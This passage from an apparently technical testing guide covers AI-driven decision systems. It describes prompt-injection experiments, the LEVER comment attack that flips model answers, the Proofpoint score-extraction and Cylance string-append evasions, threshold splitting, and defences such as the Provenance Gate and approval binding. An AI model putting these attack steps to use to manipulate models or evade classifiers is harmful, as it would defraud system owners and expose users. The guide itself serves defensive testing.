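One planted document reached the model in all 60 trials but caused only five harmful actions, each of which left an urgent incident in the ordinary queue. The tester needs both a marker test, which shows how often the planted text reaches the model, and a check of the final action, which shows how often that text causes harm.

Where the text appears can matter even more. When the researchers put a false explanation directly among the reference documents, it caused no wrong actions in 60 trials. In the text describing the case, it caused 10. In the developer's instructions to the model, it caused 60, of which 30 violated the security rule. Length and formatting also differed between the three places, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, but it suggests that testers should treat a marker found in the instructions as far more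 urgent than one found in a retrieved document.

The test also needs a control with harmless text. When the collection lacked the correct explanation of the code, the model took the wrong action in 119 of 120 trials with the false explanation and in 60 of 120 with harmless text. Half the control trials therefore went wrong without any attack, because the model lacked a fact it needed. Restoring the correct explanation lowered the counts to 55 and zero.

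The study also tested a defence that removes each untrusted source in turn, searches again and asks the model again. The application acts only if every answer agrees with the original. This blocked the one harmful action in 60 attacked trials, but it also blocked 10 of the 59 correct ones. Without an attack, it blocked 16 of 60 correct actions, 12 of them because of a logic flaw in the defence. When no untrusted source had contributed, the defence had nothing to remove and treated the missing comparison as a failure. Correcting this raised the number of correct actions allowed from 44 to 56. With so few harmful actions, the experiment can't show how well the defence would work elsewhere, but it shows why a tester should also run a defence on clean requests.

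### Comments that add no facts

JevProbe's rate of changed decisions doesn't show how many of the changes were mistakes, because a fact added by an outsider may change the right decision. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) removed this ambiguity by allowing only comments that add no facts about the case. If the facts and the question stay the same, so does the correct answer. A decision that changes must therefore be wrong either before or after the comment, so testers can detect a mistake without knowing the correct answer.

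The LEVER attack uses one language model to write comments and another to discard any that add a fact, contradict the record, give an order or claim authority. The comments can reinterpret a known fact, add a step of reasoning, propose another reading of the question, or argue that a wrong answer has better support. For example, one question was where someone would look for a set of keys. A comment acknowledged that the nightstand was a known location but called the safety deposit box the keys' "final, most secure resting place". The comment added no new information, but it helped push Jev to the wrong answer.

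Wang and colleagues started with 216 questions that Jev had answered correctly, and LEVER changed 75 of the answers (34.7%). A separate model not used in the attack found no rule violations in 65 of those 75 cases (30.1% of the 216). The success rate was 66% on questions about long stories, 22% on yes/no questions about a passage and 19% on rating film reviews. Chance explains little of this, because repeating a question without any comment changed 1.4% of the answers, and 72 of the 75 wrong answers recurred in all five repeats. Five other models did worse, with 47% to 67% of their correct answers changed.

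A comment that proposes another reading of the question arguably changes the question. When Wang and colleagues reran part of the experiment without such comments, successes fell from 20 to 15, so most of the effect remained. A stronger reason for caution is that LEVER could query the model up to 100 times per question and had access to its exact probabilities, whereas a person who comments on a support ticket may see only the outcome, days later. But an attacker who can guess the question could test comments on Jev's public service first.

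A filter that looks for commands or false facts would miss these comments, because they contain neither. Telling Jev to ignore the comments blocked 55% of the successful attacks when Wang and colleagues replayed them. But when LEVER could adapt to that instruction, its successes fell by only 30%.

### Deciding again without the outsider's text

Wang and colleagues propose a defence, the Provenance Gate, that never judges the comments. Imagine a system that decides whether a software fault is urgent. The record *s*₀ contains monitoring data, *A* contains notes from engineers whom the owner has authorised to add facts, and *U* contains comments from everyone else. The gate works as follows:

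1. The application has already asked the model about *s*₀ alone, which gave the decision *d*_b, and about *s*₀, *A* and *U* together, which gave *d*_n.
2. The gate removes *U* and asks again about *s*₀ and *A*. This gives the trusted decision, *d*_T.
3. In the same call, it asks whether anything in *A* changes the rule for deciding, as opposed to the facts.
4. If the trusted answer lies exactly on the boundary between two decisions, the gate sends the case to a person. It does the same if *d*_T differs from *d*_b and the model doesn't confirm that the rule stayed the same.
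5. Otherwise the gate returns *d*_T. If *d*_n is different, it holds the change that *U* caused and reports it.

The gate needs at most one extra call to the model, and none when *A* is empty, because *d*_T is then the same as *d*_b. It can't skip the call just because *d*_n equals *d*_b, since an engineer may have added a fact that makes the fault urgent while a stranger's comment cancelled its effect on the decision.

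Nothing the attacker writes in *U* can change the output, which depends only on *d*_b, *d*_T and the answer about the rule. The first is computed from *s*₀, and the other two from *s*₀ and *A*. The gate blocked all 75 successful attacks on Jev, as it must if implemented correctly, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code matches the design. A tester can check another implementation by changing *U* freely, keeping everything else fixed, and confirming that the final decision stays the same.

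The guarantee doesn't make the decision correct. If the model misjudges the trusted facts, the gate returns that mistake. An application would reach the same decision if it never showed *U* to the model. Computing *d*_n is still useful because it shows which cases an outsider's text would have changed, so a person can review them.

That review matters because outsiders are sometimes right. Suppose a stranger correctly reports that the software fault is deleting customers' files. The gate treats this like a manipulative comment and leaves the fault marked as not urgent until an authorised person confirms the report. Wang and colleagues accept this drawback and recommend sending such comments to a reviewer. Review takes staff time and delays decisions, and an attacker can try to persuade the reviewer instead. For some decisions, such as refunds, the outsider's message and photo are most of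 the evidence, and removing them would leave little to decide on. The gate suits decisions for which the owner already has a sufficient record and outsiders only comment on it.

The proof also assumes that identical inputs produce identical answers, which is only approximately true of Jev, and that the application labels every source correctly. An attacker who gets an unlabeled sentence into *s*₀ bypasses the gate completely, as does one who takes over an engineer's account. The marker test can check the labels. The tester plants a string in every outsider's field, then searches *s*₀ and *A*. Any string found there has entered the part of the input that the gate trusts.

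## Test scores, thresholds and exceptions

The thresholds and exceptions in function D can turn a correct answer from the model into a decision the owner meant to prevent. Someone who knows or guesses a threshold can shape a request to fall on the side that favors them, and a badly placed exception can let through a case that the model would have stopped.

### Splitting a request

The refund shop sends a $600 claim to a person but automatically pays three $200 claims. The model may be right about all three, because its task doesn't include deciding whether a person should review the combined $600 loss.

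Let *g*(*v*) be the amount the shop pays automatically for a claim that scores at least 0.80. Then *g*(*v*) = *v* up to $200 and *g*(*v*) = 0 above it, so *g*(600) = 0 but 3 × *g*(200) = 600. To find such gaps, the tester checks whether splitting ever improves the total:

*g*(*v*₁) + … + *g*(*v*ₙ) ≤ *g*(*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ)

A program can generate claims, divide them at random, and submit each whole claim to one fresh copy of the system and its parts to another. If the results break the inequality, splitting that claim is profitable.

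The natural fix is to count earlier automatic refunds for the same order toward the $200 limit. The first $200 claim then goes through and the other two wait for a human reviewer, which satisfies the shop's second invariant. The inequality still fails, because a single $600 claim gets no automatic refund, while splitting it gets $200. To satisfy the inequality, the shop would have to pay the first $200 of every claim immediately and review only the rest, but few owners would want to pay $200 toward a claim that a reviewer may reject. The shop would do better to accept the gap, document that splitting a claim may gain at most $200 per order, and have the test check that limit.

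The tester also needs to know when the count resets. If a $200 daily limit resets at midnight, a customer can collect $200 just before then and another $200 just after. A per-customer limit fails if the customer can open new accounts, so account creation needs separate tests.

Other thresholds give a benefit to large requests. PortSwigger's *Examples of business logic vulnerabilities*, a guide from a security-testing software company, describes a shop with a 10% discount on orders over $1,000. A customer adds items until the discount applies, then removes the unwanted ones and keeps the discount. A test that splits orders would miss this because there is only one order. The tester has to change the order after the discount appears and check whether the shop recalculates the discount before taking payment.

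PortSwigger also describes a bank transfer that goes ahead if the amount is no greater than the sender's balance. A transfer of −$1,000 passes that check and may move money from the recipient to the sender. In the refund shop, a claim of −$200 also meets the "at most $200" limit. If the code accepted it, the claim would lower the order's running total and make room for another automatic refund.

### Values at the edge, and every combination

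In a boundary-value test, the tester tries values just below, at and just above each threshold. The shop needs nine:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Just below | At the threshold | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, around 0.50 | Claim of $100 | 0.49: refuse | 0.50: person | 0.51: person |
| Score, around 0.80 | Claim of $100 | 0.79: person | 0.80: pay | 0.81: pay |
| Amount, around $200 | Score of 0.90 | $199.99: pay | $200.00: pay | $200.01: person |

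Testers can't make a real model return exactly 0.80 on demand, so to test the decision logic on its own, they replace the model with a few lines of code that return a chosen score.

The middle column matters more for typed decision models than for models that return long decimals. According to Tang and Zheng, Jev's probabilities have two decimal places and run from 0.01 to 1.00, with no zero in 2.4 million answers. If a developer writes "greater than 0.80" instead of "at least 0.80", every claim that scores exactly 0.80 goes to the wrong place, and there may be many such claims. A threshold of 0.795 behaves like one of 0.80, and a rule for *p* = 0 never applies. This can change if the developer switches providers. OpenAI's service, for example, returned 0.0 in Simon Willison's pelican test.

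The tester should then run some borderline claims through the real model several times, since its answers can vary between identical calls. Tests should also cover currency, because a check that compares only numbers treats 200 euros and 200 dollars as the same amount.

Boundary tests vary one condition at a time, so they can miss a bad combination. A decision table lists every combination with its outcome. Suppose regular customers complain about delays, and the shop adds an exception that pays anyone with ten or more past orders. If the code checks the exception first, the table looks like this:

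| Score | Amount | Fewer than ten orders | Ten or more orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | Up to $200 | Refuse | Pay |
| Below 0.50 | Over $200 | Refuse | Pay |
| 0.50 to 0.79 | Up to $200 | Person | Pay |
| 0.50 to 0.79 | Over $200 | Person | Pay |
| 0.80 or more | Up to $200 | Pay | Pay |
| 0.80 or more | Over $200 | Person | Pay |

The exception overrides both the model and the $200 limit for regular customers. The owner probably wanted to change only the third row, where a small claim with a middling score goes to a person. If the developer had put the exception last, after the rule that sends all remaining claims to a person, it would never have applied.

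Ten yes/no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. A computer can run a thousand combinations quickly, but no owner will decide the right outcome for each. Checking the combinations against the invariants can replace most of those decisions. For example, the program can flag every combination that leads to an automatic payment above $200, and the owner reads only those. The table covers only one request at a time, so it doesn't replace the splitting test. It also can't include an exception nobody told the tester about.

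### Scores that went back to the sender

A threshold is easier to get around when outsiders can see their scores. The security company Proofpoint sells an email filter that shows customers how it rated each message by writing several scores into the header, the technical information that mail programs usually hide. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how the scores could also reach a sender. Under some settings, the filter scored a message to a nonexistent address and passed it to the customer's mail server, which returned it as undeliverable with the scores still in the header.

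Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that uses such scores to build a copy of the filter's model. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces MITRE's record of the case, gives the steps:

1. The researchers collected emails and their scores.
2. They chose the score that seemed to say most about an email's safety. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages.
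3. They trained a small neural network to predict that score from the words in an email, ignoring their order.
4. They searched the copy for influential words. "Asset" raised the score, for example, and "unsub" lowered it.
5. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails that scored well on the real filter.

The attacker runs the fourth step entirely on their own computer, so limiting how many messages Proofpoint accepts from one sender does little to slow the search once the copy exists.

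The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* lists Proofpoint Email Protection as affected through 8 September 2019. Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected all versions but rated it low, at 3.7 out of 10. It replied that the copied score was an interim one that didn't directly block spam. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also used a second engine, which adjusts to each recipient in real time. It told customers to reject mail for nonexistent addresses before scoring it, and offered to let them remove the header.

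MITRE ATLAS describes the malicious emails as "going undetected by the system", which is a stronger claim than that they received good interim scores. Neither its summary nor Proofpoint's reply gives the number of emails that reached an inbox. The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders can use leaked scores to copy the scoring, but weaker evidence that the copy helps them get past the whole product.

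A score is more useful to an attacker than a verdict because it shows whether a change helped even when the verdict stays the same. For example, suppose a filter multiplies each of 15 features by a weight and adds up the results. If it reveals the exact total, an outsider can work out every weight by sending one starting message and 15 variations, each with a different feature changed. If it reveals only "blocked" or "delivered", the outsider learns little from most of those messages.

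Verdicts still leak information. The refund shop pays small claims at once and delays large ones, so anyone can tell which side of the limit a claim fell on. If the limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, ten claims are enough to find it, because each can halve the remaining range.

To check for leaks, the tester has the stand-in model return a distinctive score, such as 0.8137, and looks for that number in everything that leaves the system, including error messages, web traffic and log files on users' machines. This would have caught the Proofpoint leak only if the tester had written to an address that didn't exist and included the customer's mail server in the test. Searching for the number also misses scores that leave in another form, such as the words "very likely". The tester should therefore also submit the same claim twice, with the model returning 0.81 once and 0.99 the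 other time, and check whether an outsider can tell the replies apart, since both scores lead to payment.

### An exception that gave attackers a clue

BlackBerry's Cylance antivirus product used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed how to reverse most of its verdicts by adding text from a video game to the programs.

According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the product converted each file into 7,000 features, from which the model calculated a score between −1,000 for the most malicious files and +1,000 for the most harmless. A second mechanism then compared the file with a few dozen families of programs on a list of exceptions. If the file was similar enough to one of them, the list overrode the model. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added the list in a hurry to correct the model's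 mistakes.

The researchers first considered disguising malware as a listed program, but too many features would have had to match, so they used the list as a clue instead. One entry had the name of an online game, later revealed as Rocket League, and they suspected that Cylance had also retrained the main model to accept it. They extracted the text strings from the game's program file and appended them to a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. Its score rose from −852 to +999, although it still did exactly the same thing.

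When the researchers added a 60-kilobyte selection of the strings to the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019, all ten got past the product. When they added the selection more than once to files in a larger set of 384 malicious files, 88.54% of the set passed.

SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* presents the exception for the game as the cause of the model's bias. Skylight offered this only as a hypothesis, and its September update makes it less convincing, because text from many other games, including Fortnite, worked just as well. Unless those games were also on the exception list, the model probably gave better scores to text typical of games in general. The exception could override the model, but the malware got through because the model itself gave a wrong score.

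This was therefore largely evasion by the test used for earlier cases. The decision logic also contributed, because the code that prepared the features counted text that the program never used. BlackBerry added tampering checks to that code, strengthened the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate (BlackBerry, 2019).

BlackBerry also disputed the term "universal bypass", arguing that the technique defeated only one component in certain circumstances. But Skylight had run its modified files on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing had stopped them. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center, a software-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that the trick worked in 50% of Cylance's own tests and concluded that an attacker would need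 little effort at either rate. It expected the patch to stop the published strings but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". In September, Skylight reported that the home edition was still vulnerable and said it couldn't verify the fix to the business edition.

A simple test would have exposed the weakness. The tester takes files that the product correctly blocks, adds material that doesn't affect what they do, and checks that the product still blocks them. The material should come from many kinds of permitted program, since the tester won't know in advance which kind will change the result. If the product has a list of exceptions, the tester also checks which features qualify a file for it and whether an outsider can change those features.

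Rewriting a message can now work better than adding text to it. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks* (2026), a university poster, tested a phishing filter that caught 99.7% of unaltered messages. Adding harmless words changed 0.7% of verdicts when they came at the end and 3.8% when they came at the start. Having a language model rewrite the message in polished business prose changed 11.7%. These results come from one small project, but they suggest that it is worth including rewritten cases in the test.

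### When gaming pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) formally models when people will change their features to get a better decision. In its example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule *f* that accepts an input (+1) or rejects it (−1). Contestant starts with input *x* and may change it to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), choosing the *y* that maximizes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from rejection to acceptance raises *f* from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury tries to classify people correctly according to their original input *x*.

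Suppose the refund shop automatically pays $200 claims for customers with at least *k* past orders. A fraudster with no past orders can place *k* orders to qualify, losing $15 on each after reselling the goods. In units of $100, the payout is worth 2 and each order costs 0.15.

| Orders required | Cost in dollars | Cost in the model | Does the fraudster build a history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150 | 1.50 | Yes, for a profit of $50 |
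| 13 | $195 | 1.95 | Yes, for a profit of $5 |
| 14 | $210 | 2.10 | No |

The shop can therefore deter this fraudster by requiring 14 orders, though honest customers with 11 will wait for a reviewer. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, Jury can get close to the best possible result with a single threshold, set high enough to allow for the changes people will make.

The method fails when criminals can fake the feature cheaply. If someone sells accounts with invented histories for 50 cents per order, the shop would have to require 400 orders, and almost no honest customer would qualify. In the simplest version of the model, where costs rise in proportion to the change, the best rule weights each feature according to how expensive it is to change. A feature that costs nothing to fake gets no weight, however well it predicted fraud in the past. BlackBerry followed similar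 reasoning when it removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that some features, such as follower count, took ten times as much effort to change as others, such as word count. With an effort of 2 on their scale, a spammer could shift the word count by almost 20 standard deviations, or the follower count by 2. Their method beat a standard classifier even with small amounts of gaming and errors in the assumed effort, but they called the effort figures "rather arbitrary".

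*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) used a more flexible description of costs. In its first experiment, a model that didn't account for gaming fell from 81% accuracy to about 54%, barely better than chance, while one that did reached about 80%. Computational difficulty limits such methods. Hardt and colleagues proved that with unrestricted costs, even a close approximation to the best rule is hard to compute, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves the same of rules that are only locally optimal.

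The fraudster in the table also makes only one claim. If a history that costs $210 allows five false claims of $200 each, the fraudster nets $790, and 14 orders no longer deter the fraud. The model doesn't cover splitting either, because Contestant can change the content of one request but can't file three.

For every feature that an outsider can change, a tester can estimate the price of the cheapest change that would reverse a decision and compare it with everything the attacker could gain from that change. Features that cost less to change than the attacker could gain need attention first. The estimate may be too high, because criminals may have a cheaper supplier than the tester knows about.

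### Whether to keep the rules secret

If knowing a rule helps people get around it, its owner has a reason to keep it secret. Cofone and Strandburg dispute this argument in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), but first give examples of it. An FBI official said in an affidavit that revealing how the agency's phone trackers work could lead suspects to develop countermeasures. Reddit published most of its code but withheld the part that disguises vote counts, to hinder automated spam. They also cite Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky's article *The Algorithm Game* (2018) as an example of scholars' concern about gaming. MITRE ATLAS similarly advises owners of AI systems to publish less technical detail, show less precise scores and limit the number of queries.

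An explanation of a single decision can reveal as much as a published rule. "We would have paid this claim at once if it had been for $200 or less" is helpful to an honest customer, but a dishonest one can learn from it to split the next claim into parts of $200 or less.

Cofone and Strandburg reply that harmful gaming is possible only in a narrow range of cases. Whether gaming does harm depends on how closely the feature is tied to what the owner cares about, how easily people can change it, and whether the change leads to a wrong decision. Sometimes the change improves the decision. If the shop explains that it refused a claim because the photo was blurred, an honest customer can send a sharper one. Disclosure also exposes mistakes. A customer who never learns the reason for a refusal can't point out that the shop looked at someone else's photo.

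Their argument is strongest for decisions about people whose records come from somewhere else, such as a bank, because, as they note, those people can rarely falsify the data directly. A malware writer, however, controls the whole file. The strings in the Cylance case were only loosely tied to whether a program was dangerous, easy to add, and enough to cause wrong decisions. The shop's $200 limit also meets all three conditions. But the shop could safely announce that it pays once the warehouse has scanned the returned goods, because knowing this doesn't help anyone fake the scan.

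Secrecy also tends not to last. Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from decisions. They accept that some classifiers may need secrecy. Cylance had encrypted its model, but the product on each customer's computer contained the key, and its detailed log showed the scores. One of the researchers said the analysis, bypass and blog post together took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

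A system's owner can reasonably hide exact weights or thresholds that people could exploit, while explaining the rest. But the system should remain safe if they leak, so testers should assume that the attacker knows every threshold. Changing the rules often, as Proofpoint does, makes a leaked rule less useful but also makes the system harder to test and explain.

The owner can measure how much protection secrecy adds by having two testers separately try to obtain a payment that breaks an invariant. One tester gets the code and the thresholds, and the other gets only a customer account. If the first succeeds in an hour and the second in a week, secrecy has delayed a lone attacker by about a week. A group that shares its findings would need less time.

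## Test that the action matches the model's answer

A request can fall on the right side of every threshold and still end in the wrong action. The model answers one question about one set of facts. If the surrounding code changes those facts, misreads what "yes" means or attaches the answer to a different request, a correct answer can lead to an action the owner forbids.

### Three changes around a correct answer

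Dong and colleagues produced all three faults deliberately, in a small system that decides whether to grant permission, such as letting an operator use a machine. It works in five steps:

1. An extraction adapter turns the source record into structured facts. (An adapter converts information from one form to another. In this design, each adapter is a language model.)
2. A question adapter writes the question for Jev, based on the owner's policy.
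3. Jev answers.
4. An interpretation adapter passes the answer on as evidence.
5. A fixed rule approves or refuses, treating "yes" as approval.

In the refund shop, the first two steps belong to P and the last two to D. The experiments assume that an attacker controls the output of exactly one adapter. The attacker knows the policy and the final rule but can't change either of them, nor the source record, Jev or the log of Jev's answers. Dong and colleagues don't explain how someone would take over an adapter. In the experiments, ordinary code made the substitutions. An attack counted as a success only if the final decision was wrong even though Jev had correctly answered the request it received.

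The first experiment used six records that the policy required the system to refuse. The extraction adapter reported an expiry date up to five days later than the one in the source. Jev judged the altered facts correctly, and the system granted permission in all six cases. The researchers allowed up to five attempts per record, so the result doesn't show how often a single arbitrary edit would succeed.

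The second experiment used 12 cases that each failed one of the policy's requirements. The question adapter asked whether to withhold permission instead of whether to grant it. Jev correctly answered "yes" in 11 cases, and the rule approved all 11. Jev answered the other case wrongly, so the researchers didn't count it.

In the third, 12 records had met the requirements until an update, such as a suspension. The interpretation adapter passed Jev's genuine answer from before the update to the rule, and the system granted permission in all 12 cases.

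In a follow-up with six kinds of policy rule, each change also made all 36 decisions wrong, but the researchers had written those cases so that the change could reverse the decision. The experiments are small and synthetic, and they don't measure how common such failures are in real systems. They show that each fault alone can cause a wrong decision. An ordinary programming mistake could have the same effect as a compromised adapter.

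### Checks that failed and checks that worked

Dong and colleagues then measured how many of the wrong decisions each check let through:

| Change | Check | Wrong decisions let through | Valid cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later expiry date | Other checks, but no comparison with the source | 6 of 6 | Not measured |
| Later expiry date | Do the facts match the source? | 0 of 6 | 33 of 36 |
| Reversed question | Does the question reflect the policy? | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
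| Reversed question | Does "yes" mean approve? | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Old answer | Did the answer really come from Jev? | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Old answer | Does the answer belong to this request? | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Checking that an answer is authentic doesn't catch an old answer, because the old answer is authentic too. The check that worked was a binding, which ties a model's answer to the exact facts, question and action it was given for. An auditor who saw only the old question and answer also accepted the answer in all 12 cases, because neither showed the later update. A tester's log therefore has to include the current record as well as the exchange with the model.

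The source check wrongly rejected 3 of the 36 valid inputs. The true rate of false rejections is uncertain because those 36 included rewordings and renewals of the same few records. Dong and colleagues recommend sending a mismatch to review or extracting the facts again, because a mismatch doesn't prove that the person fails the requirements.

Jev can miss a conflict between the source and the extracted facts even when it is given both. In *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), researchers gave it a log of events with a one-line summary that omitted the latest update. When the outdated state was among the options, Jev chose it 61% to 100% of the time, even though the log contradicted it. Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that can write out its reasoning, rejected 95% of the outdated summaries. A slower model may be a better choice for this check, though ordinary code is enough to check a plain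 date.

The policy check missed the reversed questions because they still mentioned every condition in the policy. In the follow-up, it caught a reversal with more direct wording, so whether it catches a reversal depends on the phrasing. An application that always asks the same question can avoid this problem by comparing the question with an approved copy.

### Supply a known answer and record the action

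To test the code that acts on the model's answer, the tester again replaces the model with a stand-in that returns a chosen answer. A second stand-in replaces the payment service or the door lock and only records the commands it receives. The tester supplies every permitted answer in turn and compares each recorded command with the action that answer should cause.

HA-Jev is the smart-home application that unlocked a door when asked to lock it. If a tester supplies "turn_off" as the model's answer for a lamp, the application produces the correct command and the test passes. The same answer for the front door produces an unlock command, which reveals that "off" has two opposite meanings. The test therefore has to cover every type of device. The tester must also take the expected command from the description sent to the model, because taking it from the code would copy the mistake into the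 test.

Li and colleagues describe a similar reversal in SUPER-JEV, an application that checks whether evidence supports a claim. The application treated high confidence in the verdict "not supported" as a sign of support. A stand-in that returns "not supported" with 95% confidence would reveal this fault. The developer knew about it but left it in place because a stricter check might have blocked legitimate claims, and nobody had measured how many. Replaying past cases through the stricter check, as with a proposed invariant, would show how many it blocks.

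An action can also do more than the decision allowed. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an application approves marking an invoice as paid. The database makes that change but also creates a notification that nobody approved, and then reports success. The paper's tool, EffectMatch, holds back database changes, compares them with the approved list, and cancels them all if the two differ. On twelve business tasks, it rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

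A tester can compare copies of the database from before and after the action. An approved refund should add one payment and one entry in the refund record, and any other difference needs an explanation. This comparison won't show an email that another service sent.

Testing with a known answer also can't reveal the reversed question in Dong and colleagues' experiment. If the stand-in returns "yes", the rule approves as its developer intended, no matter what the question was. The tester has to vary the question or the facts to find that fault.

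### Reverse the question

Metamorphic testing compares a program's results for two related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to either. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose results are hard to verify. For example, it is hard to confirm that a program has found the shortest route across a large road map. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If the program gives two different lengths, at least one is wrong.

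In general, if R_in is a relation between two inputs and R_out is the relation it implies between their results, a program *f* must satisfy:

R_in(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ R_out(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) uses this method for tax returns, where the correct result is also hard to establish independently.

In a test copy of the refund shop's code, the tester changes only the question, from "Is this claim genuine?" to "Is it true that this claim is not genuine?" If the model gave probability *p* before, it should now give about 1 − *p*. A $60 claim with *p* = 0.95 should change from payment to refusal, and one with *p* = 0.05 from refusal to payment. Payment and refusal swap only when *p* is at least 0.80 or at most 0.20. A claim with *p* = 0.60 moves from a human reviewer to refusal.

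This test would catch the badly placed exception for customers with ten or more orders. The shop would pay these customers both times, which would show that the model's answer doesn't affect the decision.

A failure may also come from the model. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions for four open models. The probabilities barely moved, so about 97% to 98% of the decisions came out the wrong way round. They didn't test Jev, which appears to handle negation much better. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev 480 pairs of questions, "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?". It answered "yes" to both in 31 pairs and "no" to both in one, mostly where it was uncertain.

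The tester should therefore run the pair first with fixed answers of 0.95 and 0.05, which tests the code alone, and then with the real model. If only the second run fails, the model has probably misread the question. Someone still has to inspect the failures. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) examined 937 violations by hand in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* and found that only about 60% were real faults. They tested older models, but many of the false alarms came from the method itself, because a small change in wording can alter what a sentence means.

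A test that checks only for opposite results can miss errors. Suppose a smart-home program unlocks the door when asked to lock it and locks it when asked to unlock it. The program passes because the actions are opposites, even though both are wrong. A stronger test checks the direction of the change, requiring that making a case worse never improves its outcome. In Dong and colleagues' system, an expired credential must not gain approval if the same credential was refused while valid. The reversed question breaks this rule. In the refund shop, adding the sentence "I threw the mug at the wall" must never turn a refusal into a payment.

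Option names need a test too, because the code acts on the name while the developer's rule is in the definition. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions of two options in 1,200 questions. A model that follows the definitions should then return the other name. When the names were "yes" and "no", the swap changed which definition Jev selected in 32.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% for "0" and "1".

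Neutral names are therefore safer when the definition contains a rule that the name can't convey. For one open model, Azizi and colleagues found that replacing meaningful names with "A" and "B" raised accuracy on such rules from 74% to 89%. On ordinary classification, where the name is a useful clue, the same change lowered accuracy from 85% to 80%. Developers should repeat these tests whenever they edit a question or an option, since the meaning of an answer can change while its type stays the same.

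### Change a fact after approval

An approval is stale if it was right when the system gave it but no longer fits the facts. This can happen without an attacker. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) simulated five self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the actions that were acceptable when approved had become unacceptable eight simulation steps later.

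A freshness check cut this to between 0% and 1.8%. It estimates the time left by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent rate of change, so a reading 0.04 below its limit that has been moving by 0.01 per step gets about four steps. A sudden jump can make the estimate wrong, and a strict check may also block actions that would have been fine. A step is a different length of time in each system, so a shop can't use these rates to work out how long a refund approval remains valid.

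Someone can also cause the change on purpose. Li and colleagues attribute 49 of the 1,359 vulnerabilities they studied to reused approvals that the application failed to bind or check properly. OMP-CLASSIFIER screens commands before a computer runs them. Its model reviews a script, but another program on the same account can replace the script before it runs. The developer accepted this risk because requiring a person to approve every script would have stopped the automated work.

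The refund shop can bind each approval with a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from data and that almost certainly changes if the data does. When the model answers, the system stores

*b* = H(facts, question, rules, action)

where H is the function that calculates the fingerprint. Just before paying, the system calculates *b* again from the current values and pays only if the two match. If they differ, it makes a new decision. Checking the $200 limit again wouldn't be enough, because a customer who raises a claim from $60 to $180 stays under the limit both times.

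The tester files a $60 claim for a lamp that cost $180, has the stand-in model return 0.85, and pauses the system after approval but before payment. The tester then sets the stand-in to return 0.40, makes one change, and lets the system continue. The tester uses a fresh copy of the system for each change.

| Change during the pause | Required result |
|---|---|
| The customer raises the claim to $180 | Refuse |
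| The customer replaces the photo | Refuse |
| A till refunds the full price of the lamp | No further payment |
| The owner raises the payment threshold to 0.90 | No automatic payment |
| The customer unsubscribes from the newsletter | Pay the original $60 |

The switch to 0.40 makes a stale approval easy to spot, because if the shop pays after the customer changes the amount or the photo, it must have used the old answer. The newsletter row tests for the opposite fault, a binding so broad that irrelevant changes hold up honest customers. Choosing what the binding should include takes knowledge of the business. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes rules for reusing human approvals. It defines reuse as safe only if the comparison covers every input that matters to the decision, and sends anything that doesn't match back to a person.

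A customer might also raise the claim to $180 and then lower it back to $60, so that the fingerprints match. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) would still require a new decision, because its system cancels an approval as soon as a relevant fact changes. The simpler fingerprint is probably enough for the shop here, since the model did judge the $60 claim that the shop is about to pay. But the fingerprint alone doesn't prevent a fact from changing between the final comparison and the payment. The paper therefore requires the system to block relevant changes between the final check and the action. A test that makes its changes during the pause won't show whether the shop blocks them.

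## Test repeated, reordered and simultaneous requests

Some flaws appear only across several requests. A customer may skip a step, keep a benefit after cancelling the purchase that earned it, send two requests at the same moment, or repeat one request until the system approves it. The model can be right every time, and each request can pass every test described so far.

### Cashback that outlives the purchase

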